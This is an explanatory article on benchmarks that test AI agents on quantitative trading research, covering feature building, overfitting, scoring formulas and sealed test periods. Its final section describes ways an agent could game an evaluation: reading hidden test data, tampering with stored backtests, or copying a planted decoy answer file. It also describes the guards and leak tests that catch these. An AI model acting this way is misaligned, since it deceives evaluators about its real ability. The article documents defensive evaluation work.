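# Testing AI Agents on Quantitative Research, from Building Features to Trading on Unseen Data

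## What a quantitative research task asks of an AI agent

Quantitative research in finance is the work of turning ideas about how prices behave into rules that a computer can trade on. A researcher starts with a guess about the market, expresses it in numbers, checks it against past prices and, if it holds up, commits money to it. In 2026 several groups began testing AI agents on this whole job. An agent here is a language model that uses tools over many steps, running code, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The software that runs the model this way is called its harness, and two common ones are Claude Code and Codex CLI. A run is one complete attempt, from the instructions to the final submission.

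### One strategy from hypothesis to verdict

To show what the job involves, this section follows one invented strategy through the steps that the 2026 tests examine.

The task begins with a hypothesis: stocks that fell over the past week on unusually heavy trading tend to recover over the next few days, because hurried sellers pushed their prices too low. To test this, the agent constructs features, quantities that it computes from market data and uses as inputs to a prediction. Two are enough here: each stock's return over the past five days, and its trading volume this week divided by its average weekly volume over the past three months.

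One possible error is look-ahead, the use of information that was not available at the time of the simulated decision. Suppose the strategy trades at Tuesday's opening price, but the code for the five-day return includes Tuesday's close. The simulated trade then depends on a price that was not known until the end of the day. This error is easy to miss because the program still runs and the results look excellent.

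A prediction model then combines the features into one number per stock per day. When that number predicts a stock's return relative to other stocks, practitioners call it a factor. A simple model would average the two features' ranks, while a more complex one would learn from past returns how much weight to give each feature and under what conditions.

To see whether the factor is any good, the agent compares the order it predicted with the order that actually came about. Take a market of only five stocks, where rank 5 means the highest prediction or the highest return:

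| Stock | Predicted rank | Return rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in ranks and n the number of stocks. The squared differences add up to 4, so the result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0.

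A rank correlation of 0.8 means little on five stocks. Of the 120 possible orders of five returns, 8 would give 0.8 or more, so a random guess gets there about one day in fifteen. Researchers therefore use many stocks and average the daily figure over many days to get a measure called RankIC. Real values are tiny. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine language models developed strategies for a universe of 3,042 Chinese stocks, with feedback along the way. The RankIC of those strategies in a later year ranged from about −0.04 to 0.10. A steady 0.8 on real data would be a reason to check for look-ahead.

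A portfolio rule turns a ranking of stocks into holdings. Qian and colleagues use a simple rule that aims to hold equal amounts of the 75 highest-scored stocks. The holdings change as the scores change, and turnover is the average fraction of the portfolio that the rule replaces each day. Every replacement incurs fees and market impact, which is the amount by which an order moves the price against the trader. If the rebound strategy replaces a fifth of its portfolio daily, and each replacement (a sale plus a purchase) costs 0.1% of the sum involved, trading costs 0.02% of the portfolio a day, or about 5% over a year of 250 trading days. A strategy whose signal fades within days has to earn that much each year before it makes a profit.

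The agent can now run a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past data. Besides the return itself, the most important measures are the Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown. The Sharpe ratio is the mean return, usually in excess of some reference, divided by its volatility and annualised. An average daily excess return of 0.04% with a daily volatility of 1% gives a daily ratio of 0.04, which is multiplied by the square root of 250 to get an annual ratio of about 0.63. Maximum drawdown is the worst fall from a previous peak. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the lowest value, over all days, of (V − M)/M, where V is the portfolio's value on that day and M is its highest value so far. A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120, drops to 90 and ends at 110 has returned 10%, with a maximum drawdown of −25%.

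The first backtest usually disappoints, so the agent revises its idea. Perhaps the rebound only appears in small companies, or takes two weeks instead of a few days. A candidate is a version that the agent has implemented and tested but not yet committed to. The research period is the stretch of data on which the agent may test candidates and see the results.

Revision risks overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the research data that then fail on new data. If an agent tests 100 unrelated, worthless candidates on two years of prices, the best will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 by luck alone. Statisticians have corrections for this kind of repeated testing. Evaluators differ greatly in how many attempts they allow. Qian and colleagues stop at five candidates per run, while *Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) permits up to 100 hypotheses in each of seven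 rounds.

The agent must eventually freeze one strategy, which the evaluator runs on the sealed period, a later stretch of data used only for scoring. The agent never sees results from this period while researching. In *Quant-Arena*, the research period is 2022–2023 and the sealed period is 2024. Developers of research systems divide their data the same way. In *AQuA* (2026), which searches for trading signals in crypto and US equities, the agent receives only validation scores during its search, and the US results come from a separate window, 2021–2025.

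If the rebound strategy earns roughly as much in the sealed year as it did before, the hypothesis gains some support. If it doesn't, either the agent found a pattern in noise or the market changed, and one year of data is often too little to tell which.

### Why evaluators want such a task

Research is hard to grade because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it usually has no single correct answer, and human or AI reviews are expensive and hard to reproduce. Market data make it possible to test an idea such as the rebound hypothesis without an answer key, because a computer can replay any working strategy on later prices and produce the same score every time.

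That removes the judge, but someone still has to decide what counts as good. Zhang and colleagues give no points for a Sharpe ratio below 2, a threshold they take from practitioners' experience. Qian and colleagues publish a formula for strategy quality that gives 60% of the weight to return in excess of the market. The choice can matter. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, cite an earlier experiment on factor discovery in US stocks in which no single metric ranked the competing systems consistently.

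Quantitative research is also an attractive test because its results are noisy. A programmer usually learns something when a software test passes, but a backtest often makes worthless ideas look good and sound ones look bad. An agent will do badly if it simply keeps whatever scored highest. It has to work like an experimenter, changing one component at a time, asking which explanation a result rules out, and distrusting small differences.

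Zhang and colleagues show most clearly that this separates agents. They ran four language models on seven brokerage reports each and took the 20 candidates per run with the best research-period results. After removing the effect of common market styles, the candidates' average Sharpe ratio ranged across models from 3.67 to 3.93 in the research period and from 2.03 to 3.24 on later data. It is hard to see how any test without later data could have found this gap, since the four models looked about equal in the research period. Each model had only one run per report, so the exact ranking should be treated with some caution.

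Noise also affects the final score. A Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years is roughly a t-statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from chance. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a ratio of 2 over their 485 test days corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.79, which is hard to reach by luck. A ratio of 1 over a single year corresponds to about 1, and a worthless strategy would do that well about one time in six. Testing on a sealed period is therefore much better for exposing a careless experiment than for confirming a skilled one.

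### Other ways to test an AI on finance

Most older financial benchmarks consist of questions with answers written in advance. For example, a model might read a company's accounts and calculate a growth rate. A model can define overfitting correctly on such a test and still overfit when given a backtest engine and several hours to use it.

A second group of tests measures coding ability. In *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a model receives 903 requests for trading strategies in ordinary language and writes a program for each, which a deterministic engine then backtests. *BacktestBench* (2026) tests whether a model can go from a verbal description of a strategy to a finished backtest, including fetching the data, and *Backtrader-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can operate a backtest engine and read its output correctly. These skills matter because a program that silently misstates the Sharpe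 ratio ruins every decision based on it. But the prompt supplies the strategy, or at least the request for one, so the agent does not have to run many experiments to find out which idea is credible.

In other tests, the language model itself is the trader. In StockBench, each agent starts with $100,000 and 20 large US stocks. Every morning for 82 trading days, from March to June 2025, it reads prices, company figures and news, and increases, reduces or holds each position. The result is a sequence of decisions, whereas quantitative research produces a program or a trained model that anyone can run again on other years, examine part by part, or compare with a version that lacks one feature.

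The StockBench results also show how little we can conclude from a short trading record. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggle to beat a portfolio that buys and holds all 20 stocks. In their results table, however, 8 of 13 models earned a higher return than that portfolio, by at most 2.1 percentage points. The standard deviation between repeated runs was 1.7 points for Kimi-K2, one of the eight, so I would not conclude from these results that most models can or cannot beat the portfolio.

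### From machine-learning benchmarks to whole research runs

The idea of grading an agent on a long experimental job comes from machine learning. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) introduced MLAgentBench, in which an agent reads and writes files, runs code and tries to build a better model for a given dataset. Success rates for an agent built on GPT-4 ranged from almost 90% on well-known older datasets down to 10% on recent competitions and 0% on some newer research problems. Huang and colleagues named long-term planning as one of the main weaknesses.

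A year later, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with the human entrants in 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. The best agent reached medal level in 16.9% of the competitions. By February 2026, the best entries without known leakage of test answers on the leaderboard of OpenAI's *mle bench* had reached 61.3%. A higher entry, at 77.8%, is marked for such leakage. In November, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% within the standard 24 hours and 76.0% within 48.

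Agents have become good at this sort of work, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and an obvious metric to improve. Where they had to make new test sets, they also checked that these resembled the originals. There is no such guarantee in markets, where next year's prices may not behave like last year's.

Trading benchmarks followed in 2025. StockBench was one. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models manage portfolios for 50 days in live stock and prediction markets, and high scores on general-purpose benchmarks did not reliably carry over to trading. By August 2026 there was enough for a survey. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, divide the work into five stages: factor mining (the search for variables that predict returns), signal discovery (forming a trading view from factors or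 other evidence), portfolio construction, order execution and risk management. They then checked which of these 20 published systems treat as a core function:

| Stage | Systems, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Factor mining | 4 |
| Signal discovery | 20 |
| Portfolio construction | 8 |
| Order execution | 3 |
| Risk management | 9 |

Only four systems cover all five stages even partly, and only two treat all five as core. These counts include only the systems that Hua and colleagues chose to review, not the whole field, but the imbalance is large. The five stages are also those of a trading operation and don't include revising a hypothesis or committing to one candidate, so a system could cover all five and still have no good way to decide which of its fifty backtests to believe. The 15 benchmarks in the survey fall into four groups (strategy construction, offline trading, live markets and reliability),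 none of which grades a complete research run.

Tests of that kind appeared in autumn 2026, with *Quant-Arena* in October and *Report2Alpha-Bench* and the study by Bencsik and colleagues in November. Even these leave some of the steps to the evaluator. *Quant-Arena* lets the agent build features from raw records of orders and trades but fixes the portfolio rule. *Report2Alpha-Bench* starts the agent from a brokerage report and uses a fixed rule to pick the factors that count. Bencsik and colleagues supply 178 ready-made features and have the agent train models, validate them and stake a virtual $10 on their later accuracy, but the stakes do not represent an actual portfolio.

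## How a complete run is set up and scored

*Quant-Arena*, *Report2Alpha-Bench* and the study by Bencsik and colleagues at the company Everesteer leave different decisions to the agent, so a high score means something different in each.

### Five evaluations and one frozen program

In *Quant-Arena*, the agent starts without a hypothesis. It receives daily prices and the raw order and trade records for the 3,042 stocks, and must write a Python program that scores each stock. The list of stocks stays the same throughout. It includes companies that left the exchange during the period, because testing only on survivors makes almost any strategy look better than it is.

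The agent may divide 2022–2023 into its own training and validation parts. Each of its five official evaluations on those two years provides summary figures on the strategy's returns, ranking quality and market coverage, plus any error messages. Qian and colleagues also run a one-shot track, in which the agent writes its program without performance feedback. Each track ends with one frozen program.

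The evaluator trades by applying the 75-stock rule in a simulated cash account. It buys in lots of 100 shares, deducts trading costs, pays no interest on idle cash and sells all holdings at the end of the period.

The score for the research period is

S_in = 90Q + 10D

Q measures the quality of the strategy. Return in excess of the market determines 60% of Q, and that part is worth 54 of the 100 points in S_in. D rewards the use of diverse features. An agent can declare up to 300 features, but the evaluator groups those that move together, uses a regression to check which groups influence the ranking of stocks, and measures the result against a fixed scale of 32. Three hundred near-copies of one feature would therefore earn very little.

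The total combines the research period with the sealed period:

S = 0.3 S_in + 0.7 S_out

One run by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.19 on the research period and 40.65 on the sealed year, for a total of 0.3 × 47.19 + 0.7 × 40.65 = 42.61. Because the research period counts for 30%, an agent that overfits still gets some credit for results that were partly luck.

Qian and colleagues do not publish the rule for S_out, although it decides 70% of the total. Two one-shot runs had almost the same annualised losses in 2024, 9.9% and 9.8%, and similar drawdowns, but their sealed-period scores were 34.9 and 30.5. The higher-scoring run had a RankIC of 0.040 and the other had 0.000. The rule therefore probably rewards good ranking as well as return, though the two strategies may also have differed in the diversity of their features. Keeping the rule secret makes it harder to tune a strategy to it, but also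 prevents outsiders from recomputing the total or testing whether another reasonable formula would change the order of the models.

The leaderboard has a good safeguard against selective reporting. It publishes the result of every run automatically, keeps failed and cancelled runs on record, and does not let participants withdraw a bad result. Participants can still submit again, within a daily limit, so the best of many entries may be partly due to luck, but readers can see how many attempts came before it.

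### A pool of factors that a rule selects

*Report2Alpha-Bench* gives an agent a brokerage report, 1,454 fields of market data, and tools for compiling and testing code. The report covers a subject such as price jumps or recurring candlestick patterns, and is usually dozens of pages long, with formulas and charts. The agent has to develop the report's core idea into factors that still work on later data, but it doesn't have to reproduce the report faithfully.

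The agent writes a research plan, then works through its seven rounds, numbered 0 to 6, and writes each hypothesis as a factor in C++. Fixed code then checks that the factor compiles, runs, covers enough stocks and does not assign every stock the same value. The agent has up to three chances to repair a failure. Factors that pass go into a backtest on 2022–2023. The agent then receives feedback that includes the return and Sharpe ratio for each of ten groups of stocks, ordered by factor value, as well as turnover and results by quarter.

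In the next round the agent receives only the latest feedback and an index of older files, so it has to look up earlier details. A run takes between 1.6 and 7.9 hours. The limit is 100 hypotheses a round, or 700 in all, but few agents come near it. The median per run was between 97 and 210, depending on the model.

Zhang and colleagues give the agent extensive advice on how to do research. Their prompt for reflecting on results has about 26,000 Chinese characters. In it, they ask the agent to keep a tree of every candidate, including the failures, to consider several explanations for a result, and to write its next step as a prediction that could turn out false. They also ask for ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component and leave the rest unchanged. They had noticed that models without such guidance tended to pursue the best score in the research period, but they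 have not tested this in a controlled experiment. The scores therefore measure how a model performs under expert instructions, and a model that needs those instructions less may gain less from them.

The fixed rule that picks the factors for scoring builds a factor pool from everything the agent tested, using only results from the research period:

1. It sorts the candidates by Sharpe ratio and drops any below 3.
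2. Starting at the top, it adds a candidate if the correlation of its daily returns with those of every factor already in the pool is below 0.6.
3. It removes factors that use look-ahead and does not replace them.

Suppose a run produced candidates with Sharpe ratios of 4.5, 4.3, 3.4 and 2.8. The rule selects the one at 4.5. It skips the one at 4.3 if its correlation with the first is 0.9, because the two are nearly the same strategy. It selects the one at 3.4 if its correlation with the first is 0.2, and rejects the one at 2.8 because it is below 3. An agent therefore gains more from finding a second, different strategy that works than from refining its first.

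The scorer combines the pool into a single signal, with weights that depend on how each factor performed over the previous 60 trading days, and runs it on 2024–2025. Each day it removes the part of returns that common market styles explain and splits the stocks into ten equal groups by signal. The daily excess return x is the average of the five highest groups minus the average of all ten. The annualised Sharpe ratio of x, written S, determines the score of the run:

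score = 0 if S < 2, and 100 × min(S/6, 1) if S ≥ 2

An empty pool scores 0, and full marks require a Sharpe ratio of 6. The score jumps from 0 to 33 points when the ratio reaches the threshold of 2.00. In practice, one pool with a ratio of 1.93 scored 0, and another with 2.37 scored 39.5. Each model's average covers only seven reports, so a near miss like the first lowers it by almost five points.

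The scorer also uses a much larger part of the ranking than *Quant-Arena* does. It compares the top half of the market with the whole, whereas a portfolio of 75 stocks depends on the top 2.5%. A factor that sorts thousands of stocks fairly well but makes mistakes at the very top could therefore score well here but badly in *Quant-Arena*. The scorer does not deduct trading costs.

To find out where a score comes from, Zhang and colleagues select other sets of factors from the same run and score them in the same way. They call these sets controls:

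- The report baseline applies the pool rule to the candidates from round 0 alone.
- The own pick is the submission that the agent chose at the end of its research.
- Best in training is the single candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio in the research period.

They also average the individual scores of the 20 best research-period candidates. This average describes the quality of the candidates, but no one could have followed it as a strategy. In one run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same research produced scores of 35.4 for the report baseline, 38.9 for both the own pick and best in training, and 56.0 for the pool.

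Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in how they chose the seven reports. They sorted reports by difficulty using the 2022–2023 results of earlier automated runs, but the feedback in those runs included data from 2024, so information from the sealed period may have influenced which reports looked promising. The agents under test did not see that feedback, so the problem affects the difficulty of the tasks more than the comparison between models.

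### Ten prompts and a $10 balance

Bencsik and colleagues leave out feature construction and study the steps that follow it. Their data describe futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. Contract names and dates are hidden. Each row gives the ready-made features of one instrument on one day. The target, which the agent has to predict, is the 20-day return, adjusted for volatility and ranked across instruments. In some versions of the task, a model may also learn from 14 other targets, which do not count towards the score.

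The study has a standalone part and a platform part. In the standalone part, the agent receives one file with targets and a later one without, three processor cores and about 40 minutes. It writes predictions for the later file, and its score is the RankIC over four periods of about a year each. There is no portfolio and no money. What changes is the prompt, which comes in ten versions:

| Prompt | What it asks for | What it newly leaves to the agent |
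|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed equal-weight model | Which features to use, and their signs |
| 2 | Ridge regression, with a prescribed validation method | The weights and how strongly to shrink them |
| 3 | LightGBM trained on ranks | The decision trees and their settings |
| 4 | Any gradient-boosted trees | The error that training minimises |
| 5 | Any single model | The type of model and the validation method |
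| 6 | Any single model, trained on any targets | Which targets to learn from |
| 7 | Up to five models, combined | How to combine them |
| 8 | Anything that scores well | The whole procedure, including changes to the finished predictions |
| 9 | A model "for this tournament" | Finding out which target and measure count |
| 10 | "Train a model which scores high" | Everything, including how to read the data |

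A signed equal-weight model gives every chosen feature the same weight, with a plus or minus sign for whether it counts for or against an instrument. The rebound strategy would be such a model if it subtracted the rank of each stock's five-day return from the rank of its trading volume. Ridge regression learns a separate weight for each feature but shrinks the weights towards zero, which limits overfitting. LightGBM builds gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

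Four Claude models each attempted every prompt five times, for 200 runs in total. This repetition is a strength of the design compared with the other two studies, which did not repeat their runs.

In the platform part, the agent works in a hosted environment and must work for much longer. It receives a single message, builds its models, uploads them and can check their scores on a practice year. Four private rounds of about a year each then open in sequence. In each round, the agent must download the new data, submit predictions and decide how much of a virtual balance, initially $10, to stake on each of its models. An agent that ends its session before the first round earns nothing, even if it has built an excellent model.

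The platform scores model m in round r as follows:

s = (2/π) × arctan((π/2) × (FIT + UNQ + INOV))

All three quantities measure how closely the predictions move with the target. To calculate FIT, the platform ranks the predictions each day, maps the ranks onto a normal distribution and takes their covariance with the target. UNQ is the same covariance after subtracting the part of the predictions that the company's own benchmark model explains. INOV instead subtracts the part explained by an equal-weight average of a fixed set of core features. The arctangent keeps the score between −1 and 1 and hardly changes small values.

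The balance after each round is

B_r = B_(r−1) + Σ x_m s_m

where x_m is the stake on model m, and the stakes together cannot exceed the previous balance. The signed equal-weight models on the platform had an average FIT of 0.027, UNQ of 0.006 and INOV of 0.022. These add up to 0.055, and the arctangent leaves the score at about 0.055. An agent that staked everything on such a model in all four rounds would turn $10 into about $12.40.

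Earnings on this platform therefore depend on originality as well as accuracy. An exact copy of the benchmark would have a UNQ of zero, however well it predicted. An agent that independently builds much the same model as the company's researchers earns less than its forecasting ability would suggest, so a low balance alone does not show that its predictions were poor.

The four rounds are also sealed slightly less strictly than 2024 is in *Quant-Arena*. The platform never reveals the targets, and the agent stakes before it learns its score. But the balance changes after each round, so an agent can consider how round 1 went before staking in round 2. This is realistic for someone managing money, and it makes the later rounds partly a test of how the agent responds to results.

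Bencsik and colleagues ran 128 agents in five platform experiments. They varied the type of model the prompt asked for, whether the agent could make one model or up to ten, and whether it could set its own stakes. Before the last experiment, they changed the scoring so that UNQ is zero on days when the benchmark has a negative FIT, with a similar rule for INOV. Returns from that experiment are therefore comparable only with each other. The study also covers hackathons, where people brought their own agents and prompts. The hackathon results are more realistic but much harder to attribute to a model.

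### Which decisions belong to the agent

The next table compares the platform version of the Everesteer study with the other two designs. "Evaluator" includes any rule or code that the agent cannot change.

| Step | *Quant-Arena* | *Report2Alpha-Bench* | Everesteer platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting idea | Agent | Brokerage report, which the agent develops | Prompt or agent, depending on the experiment |
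| Features | Agent, from raw records | Agent, from 1,454 fields | Evaluator supplies 178, agent selects |
| Prediction model | Agent | Agent writes factors, evaluator combines them | Agent, within the limits of the prompt |
| Tests during research | Agent, plus up to five official evaluations | Evaluator, after each of seven rounds | Agent, plus scores on a practice year |
| Final choice | Agent | Evaluator | Agent |
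| Use of the predictions | Evaluator buys 75 stocks | Evaluator compares ten groups of stocks | Agent stakes on models, in some experiments under instructions |
| Sealed-period score | Evaluator, rule unpublished | Evaluator, rule published | Evaluator, rule published |

*Quant-Arena* gives the agent the most freedom over the research, since the agent starts from raw records and has to choose its final strategy. Of the three, only the Everesteer platform lets the agent decide how much to risk. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, the agent doesn't choose a final factor, so a run can score well even if the agent would have submitted the wrong one.

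Evaluators also choose what to compare the agents with, and two of the three groups have a commercial interest in the comparison. Qian and colleagues include their own proprietary strategy, Kepler-1 from the company Einsia AI, which scores 77.6, while the best agent scores 51.3. The agents had to commit without feedback from 2024, but the benchmark appeared after that year had ended. Because Kepler-1 is secret, outsiders cannot check whether knowledge of 2024 influenced its design. The paper also compares every agent with an equal-weight portfolio of the whole market, which is a more useful reference because anyone can reproduce it.

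Bencsik and colleagues disclose that they build and operate both the platform and its benchmark model, which none of the agents in their controlled experiments beat. The company holds the targets for the private rounds, so comparing the agents with the benchmark is fair only if its researchers built the benchmark without using those targets. The benchmark also affects the agents' scores through UNQ. None of this affects comparisons between agents that ran under the same rules, so those comparisons deserve more trust than the gap between the agents and the company's own model.

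Zhang and colleagues avoid an outside opponent by comparing each run with its own round 0.

### Isolating one step

We can't tell from a final score which step went well or badly. A poor result in 2024 could come from useless features, a badly trained model, an unlucky choice between two candidates or a portfolio rule that didn't suit the signal. The three studies use different methods to narrow down the cause.

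One method is to fix every step after the ranking. If two agents' rankings go through the same 75-stock rule and the same trading costs, any difference between their results must come from the rankings. This method is easy to run and understand, but it measures a ranking only as that particular rule uses it. Even a fixed portfolio rule can also leave an agent free to choose when to be in the market. The best-scoring agent in *Quant-Arena* held stocks on just 61 days of 2024 and stayed in cash for the rest of the year, so its result depended heavily on that timing.

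An evaluator can also replay alternative selections from the same run, as Zhang and colleagues do with their controls. The candidates stay the same, so the difference between the agent's own pick and the best in training cannot come from one run having had better ideas than another. The evaluator also doesn't have to run the model again. But the alternatives have to be comparable, and here they are not entirely. Agents were instructed to choose mainly on a factor's logic, and their objective penalised turnover, which does not count in the score. An agent could therefore lose to the fixed rule just by following its instructions.

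A replay also can't show what an agent would have done in a different situation. The report baseline is meant to represent only an implementation of the report, but round 0 usually contains several ablations and a few new directions as well as the report's formula, so it already includes some original research. An agent that expects six more rounds may also use the first to explore, while one that knew it had a single round would probably concentrate on its most promising factor. The difference between the baseline and the full pool is therefore a good measure of what the later rounds added to this run, but a weaker measure of how well the agent would do if it had to stop early.

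Bencsik and colleagues apply a similar replay to money. For each agent, they calculate the return its models would have earned if it had staked its full balance in equal parts. Let A be the average actual return of a group of agents, E the average return with equal stakes, and E* the same average for only those agents that took part in every round. The gap between groups a and b is then

A_a − A_b = [(A_a − E_a) − (A_b − E_b)] + (E_a − E*_b) + (E*_b − E_b)

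The term in square brackets is the effect of staking, the middle term is the effect of model quality, and the last is the effect of missed rounds. Suppose group a earned 20% and would have earned 19% with equal stakes. Group b earned 10% and would have earned 12% with equal stakes, or 15% counting only agents that never missed a round. Of the 10-point gap, 3 points come from staking, 4 from model quality and 3 from missed rounds. The calculation assumes that agents that stayed to the end built models like those of agents that dropped out. If the more reliable agents also built better models, the last term will include some of the effect of poor modelling.

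The standalone experiments instead use ten prompts that give agents control of one decision at a time, with new agents run at each level. This shows how agents behave when they have the choice, which a replay cannot show. It also requires many more runs, because two agents with identical prompts often produce different models, and with five runs per AI model and prompt, a moderate difference is easy to miss.

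The step from Prompt 2 to Prompt 3 also changes two things at once. Prompt 2 specifies ridge regression and exactly how to validate it, with a gap between training and validation data. Prompt 3 changes the model to LightGBM and drops the validation instruction. If results get worse, the cause could be the harder model or the freedom to validate it badly. An extra prompt that specified LightGBM but kept the prescribed validation would separate the two causes. The one-shot and iterative tracks of *Quant-Arena* are simpler to compare because feedback is the only planned difference, though the first drafts in each pair of runs also differ in quality by chance.

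In other fields, evaluators can give an agent the correct answer to an earlier step and see whether it can finish the job, an option mostly unavailable in finance. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, tested agents on a seven-stage analysis of fly behaviour, from tracking the insects in video to the final statistical tests. They ran most stages separately as well as the whole chain, then inserted correct data at two points to locate the failures. In software engineering, *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) gives coding agents one kind of correct information at a time to estimate the most each kind could contribute.

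There is no correct factor for 2024 to insert in place of the agent's work, so the closest option is to insert professional work, as Bencsik and colleagues do with their 178 features. This removes feature construction as a source of failure, but nobody knows how far those features are from the best possible ones.

The neuroscience results also give a reason not to test steps only in isolation. Agents reliably passed some stages in isolation but failed them more often as part of the full pipeline. Horstmann and colleagues graded three of these stages independently of the earlier output, so the extra failures there did not come from inherited errors. The same work was apparently harder for the agents when it was part of a long job. A good result on a standalone prediction task may therefore overstate how well an agent will do when it also has to keep track of time, meet submission deadlines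 and manage a balance.

Another experiment in *ORACLE-SWE* would carry over to markets more easily. A stronger model extracts the useful information from a task, and a weaker model then uses it to attempt the task. In quantitative research, one model could propose and test candidates and another could choose among them, without anyone needing to know the right answer. If choices were better whenever a particular model made them, that would be direct evidence of that model's skill at selection. Zhang and colleagues instead use the same model for every call in a run, so that they can attribute the score to that model.

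## Keeping the later data unseen

A sealed period tests an agent properly only if the agent has no information about it beforehand. Later prices can reach an agent through its environment, meaning the files, tools and websites it uses during a run. The language model can also contain information about them already, because its pretraining on an enormous collection of text includes articles about what markets did. Locking away every file from 2024 doesn't remove what a model learned about 2024 in training, so the two problems need separate defences.

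### Leaks through the environment

The basic defence is a data interface that returns nothing from after the simulated date. If the simulated date is 3 May and the agent asks for a stock's history, it gets a history that ends on 3 May. This works well for daily prices, but news is harder to date correctly.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much a dating error can inflate a backtest's returns. Many backtests match each headline to the closing price of its calendar day, so a company that reports at 16:05 seems to have reported before the 16:00 close. On 2026 data, Wang tested a rule of holding a stock for a day after a headline about good earnings or a raised outlook, and betting against it after a bad one. With headlines matched by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the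 next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the close.

Web access is harder still to control. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search the web and then forecast share prices, relative returns, reactions to events and company results. It compared forecasts of past events, whose outcomes were already online, with forecasts of events that had not happened yet. All the past events came after the models' training, so memory could not explain a difference. With ordinary search, the two sets of scores differed by 0.120 on average, on tasks where most scores lay between 0.4 and 0.8. Rejecting pages with too late a publication date cut the gap to 0.062, but some pages had probably changed after the date they displayed. A second language model then read every page and discarded anything with later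 or doubtful information, which reduced the gap to 0.029. These figures come from one-week windows in the US market, but evaluators should still disconnect the web when an agent doesn't need it for a research task.

Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about which of their rules the software enforces. They call a rule a mechanism if breaking it makes the run fail, and a convention if it depends on the prompt, the workflow and a check of the logs afterwards.

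| Rule in *Report2Alpha-Bench* | Type | Evidence that it held |
|---|---|---|
| Market data and reports are read-only, and the scorer works offline | Mechanism | Checks at startup and tests of the scoring container |
| Factors must not use look-ahead | Mechanism | Automatic check of the source code |
| The agent must not read market data from the test period | Convention | A log search found no such command |
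| The agent must not use the network | Convention | A log search found no web search, download or installation |
| The agent must not tune to the scoring configuration | Convention | One read, of content that the prompts already disclosed |

The most important rule, against reading the 2024–2025 data, is only a convention. A log search is decent evidence that no agent openly looked for the answers. It is weaker evidence against accidental reads, because a script that loads a whole table and then filters it by date may look harmless in the log. Zhang and colleagues also mention that the agent could write to the folder containing the research-period backtests, which decide which factors enter the pool, and that the scorer did not rerun those backtests. They report no sign of tampering. Keeping the later data on another machine and rerunning the backtests before scoring would easily close both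 gaps.

Bencsik and colleagues keep the targets for the scored years off the agent's machine. In the standalone experiments, a guard also blocks tool calls that reach outside the agent's workspace, and a decoy answer file with invented targets is placed where an agent searching the machine would find it. An agent that copied the file would produce predictions that match the invented targets, but no run matched them better than chance. This is stronger evidence than a log search because it depends on what the agent submitted, regardless of the commands it used, but it covers only that one file.

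Each target covers returns up to 21 trading days ahead, so a target from the last days of the training data would reveal part of the next period. Bencsik and colleagues therefore leave out 41 trading days after the training data and another 88 between the practice year and the first scored round. A smaller risk remains within the scored years, where the targets are hidden but the features could partly reveal them. In the standalone part, the agent receives the features for all four years in one file, and a feature that describes the past month's return contains much of the same information as a target from a month earlier. An agent could exploit this if it could link one instrument's rows from day to day. The typical RankIC of a little over 0.1 does not suggest that any agent did, since a successful link would have produced far higher values.

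### Replacing the future with random numbers

An agent can also use data too early by mistake, even when its code reads only permitted files. Zhang and colleagues look for this with a static check, which examines the source code without running it. The check traces every value in a factor back through the functions that produce it, to see whether the value was available at the market's open. If it can't trace a value, it removes the factor as a precaution. In one run, the check removed every factor because they all read the same day's close. But it can only find errors that its rules cover.

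A more general test is to change the later data and check whether the agent's earlier inputs change. Wang replays a finished run on three copies of the market in which random values replace every price and headline after a chosen cut-off day. The agent's inputs up to that day must stay identical, byte for byte. If they differ, the agent was receiving information from after the cut-off. Comparing inputs rather than decisions is sensible because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The test also takes almost no computation, since it reuses the model's recorded replies.

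An evaluator can easily choose the wrong cut-off day. Suppose an agent decides on days 5, 10 and 15, and a bug adds the next day's return to its prompt. If the evaluator randomises everything after day 12, the prompt on day 10 still contains the real return for day 11, so it doesn't change and the evaluator misses the bug. If the evaluator randomises everything after day 10, the return for day 11 becomes random, and the resulting change in the day 10 prompt exposes the bug.

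Wang ran into this problem with real runs. The agents decided at every fifth close, but the software placed its cuts at 30%, 55% and 80% of each period, as if they decided every day. Wang planted four bugs in four recorded runs from each of three years:

- headlines joined by calendar date;
- the next day's return in the prompt;
- headline times read four hours early;
- some headlines dated three days early.

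In the 2026 runs, none of the cuts fell on a decision day, and the test caught only the headlines dated three days early. After Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the test caught all 48 planted leaks and raised no false alarms.

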